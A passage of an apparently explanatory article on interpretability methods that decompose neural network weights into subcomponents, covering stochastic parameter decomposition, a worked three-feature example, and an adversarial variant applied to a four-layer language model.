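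Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), the method they proposed instead, drops linearisation as well. It splits each weight matrix into subcomponents, each the outer product of two vectors, and allows more subcomponents than the rank of the matrix. For every input, a small network assigns each subcomponent an importance $g$ between 0 and 1. SPD multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between $g$ and 1, and trains the subcomponents and the small network together to keep the output the same, while a penalty pushes the importances towards zero. A subcomponent counts as unimportant only if removing any amount of it leaves the output unchanged, so SPD tests finite changes, whereas LIB uses derivatives.

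In the three-feature example, the weights into the three ReLUs form a matrix of rank 2 whose rows are $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$. This matrix is the sum of three subcomponents, one more than its rank, each holding one row and zeros elsewhere. When feature 1 is active, the weighted sums are $(1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$. Shrinking the second and third subcomponents by any amount moves the last two numbers towards zero, and the ReLUs still output $(1, 0, 0)$. So each input needs only one of the three subcomponents. A split along two perpendicular axes, such as SVD gives, needs both parts for at least two of the three features.

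Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested SPD only on small networks with known answers, and later work extended it to a single layer of GPT2-small. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), replaces SPD's random amounts with amounts chosen to do the most damage to the model's output. This makes SPD's test stricter but doesn't drop any more of LIB's assumptions.

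The researchers compared VPD's subcomponents with transcoders, separate models trained to imitate an MLP layer through sparse features. The subcomponents were about as interpretable and split features less. In the attention layers they typically spanned several heads. As a demonstration, the researchers also edited by hand the weights the model uses to predict emotions. The model is tiny by current standards, but it is a language model, and LIB produced almost no useful results on language models.

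VPD keeps one idea from the theory behind LIB, that a network leaves much of its parameter space unused. LIB discards a direction only if it is unused on every input in the dataset. VPD starts from the idea that many weights are unused on any single input, because they read from directions where the activation has no component or feed ReLUs that are off. In the three-feature layer, LIB discards nothing because both dimensions vary and both matter to the next layer, but on each input two of the three subcomponents are unused.
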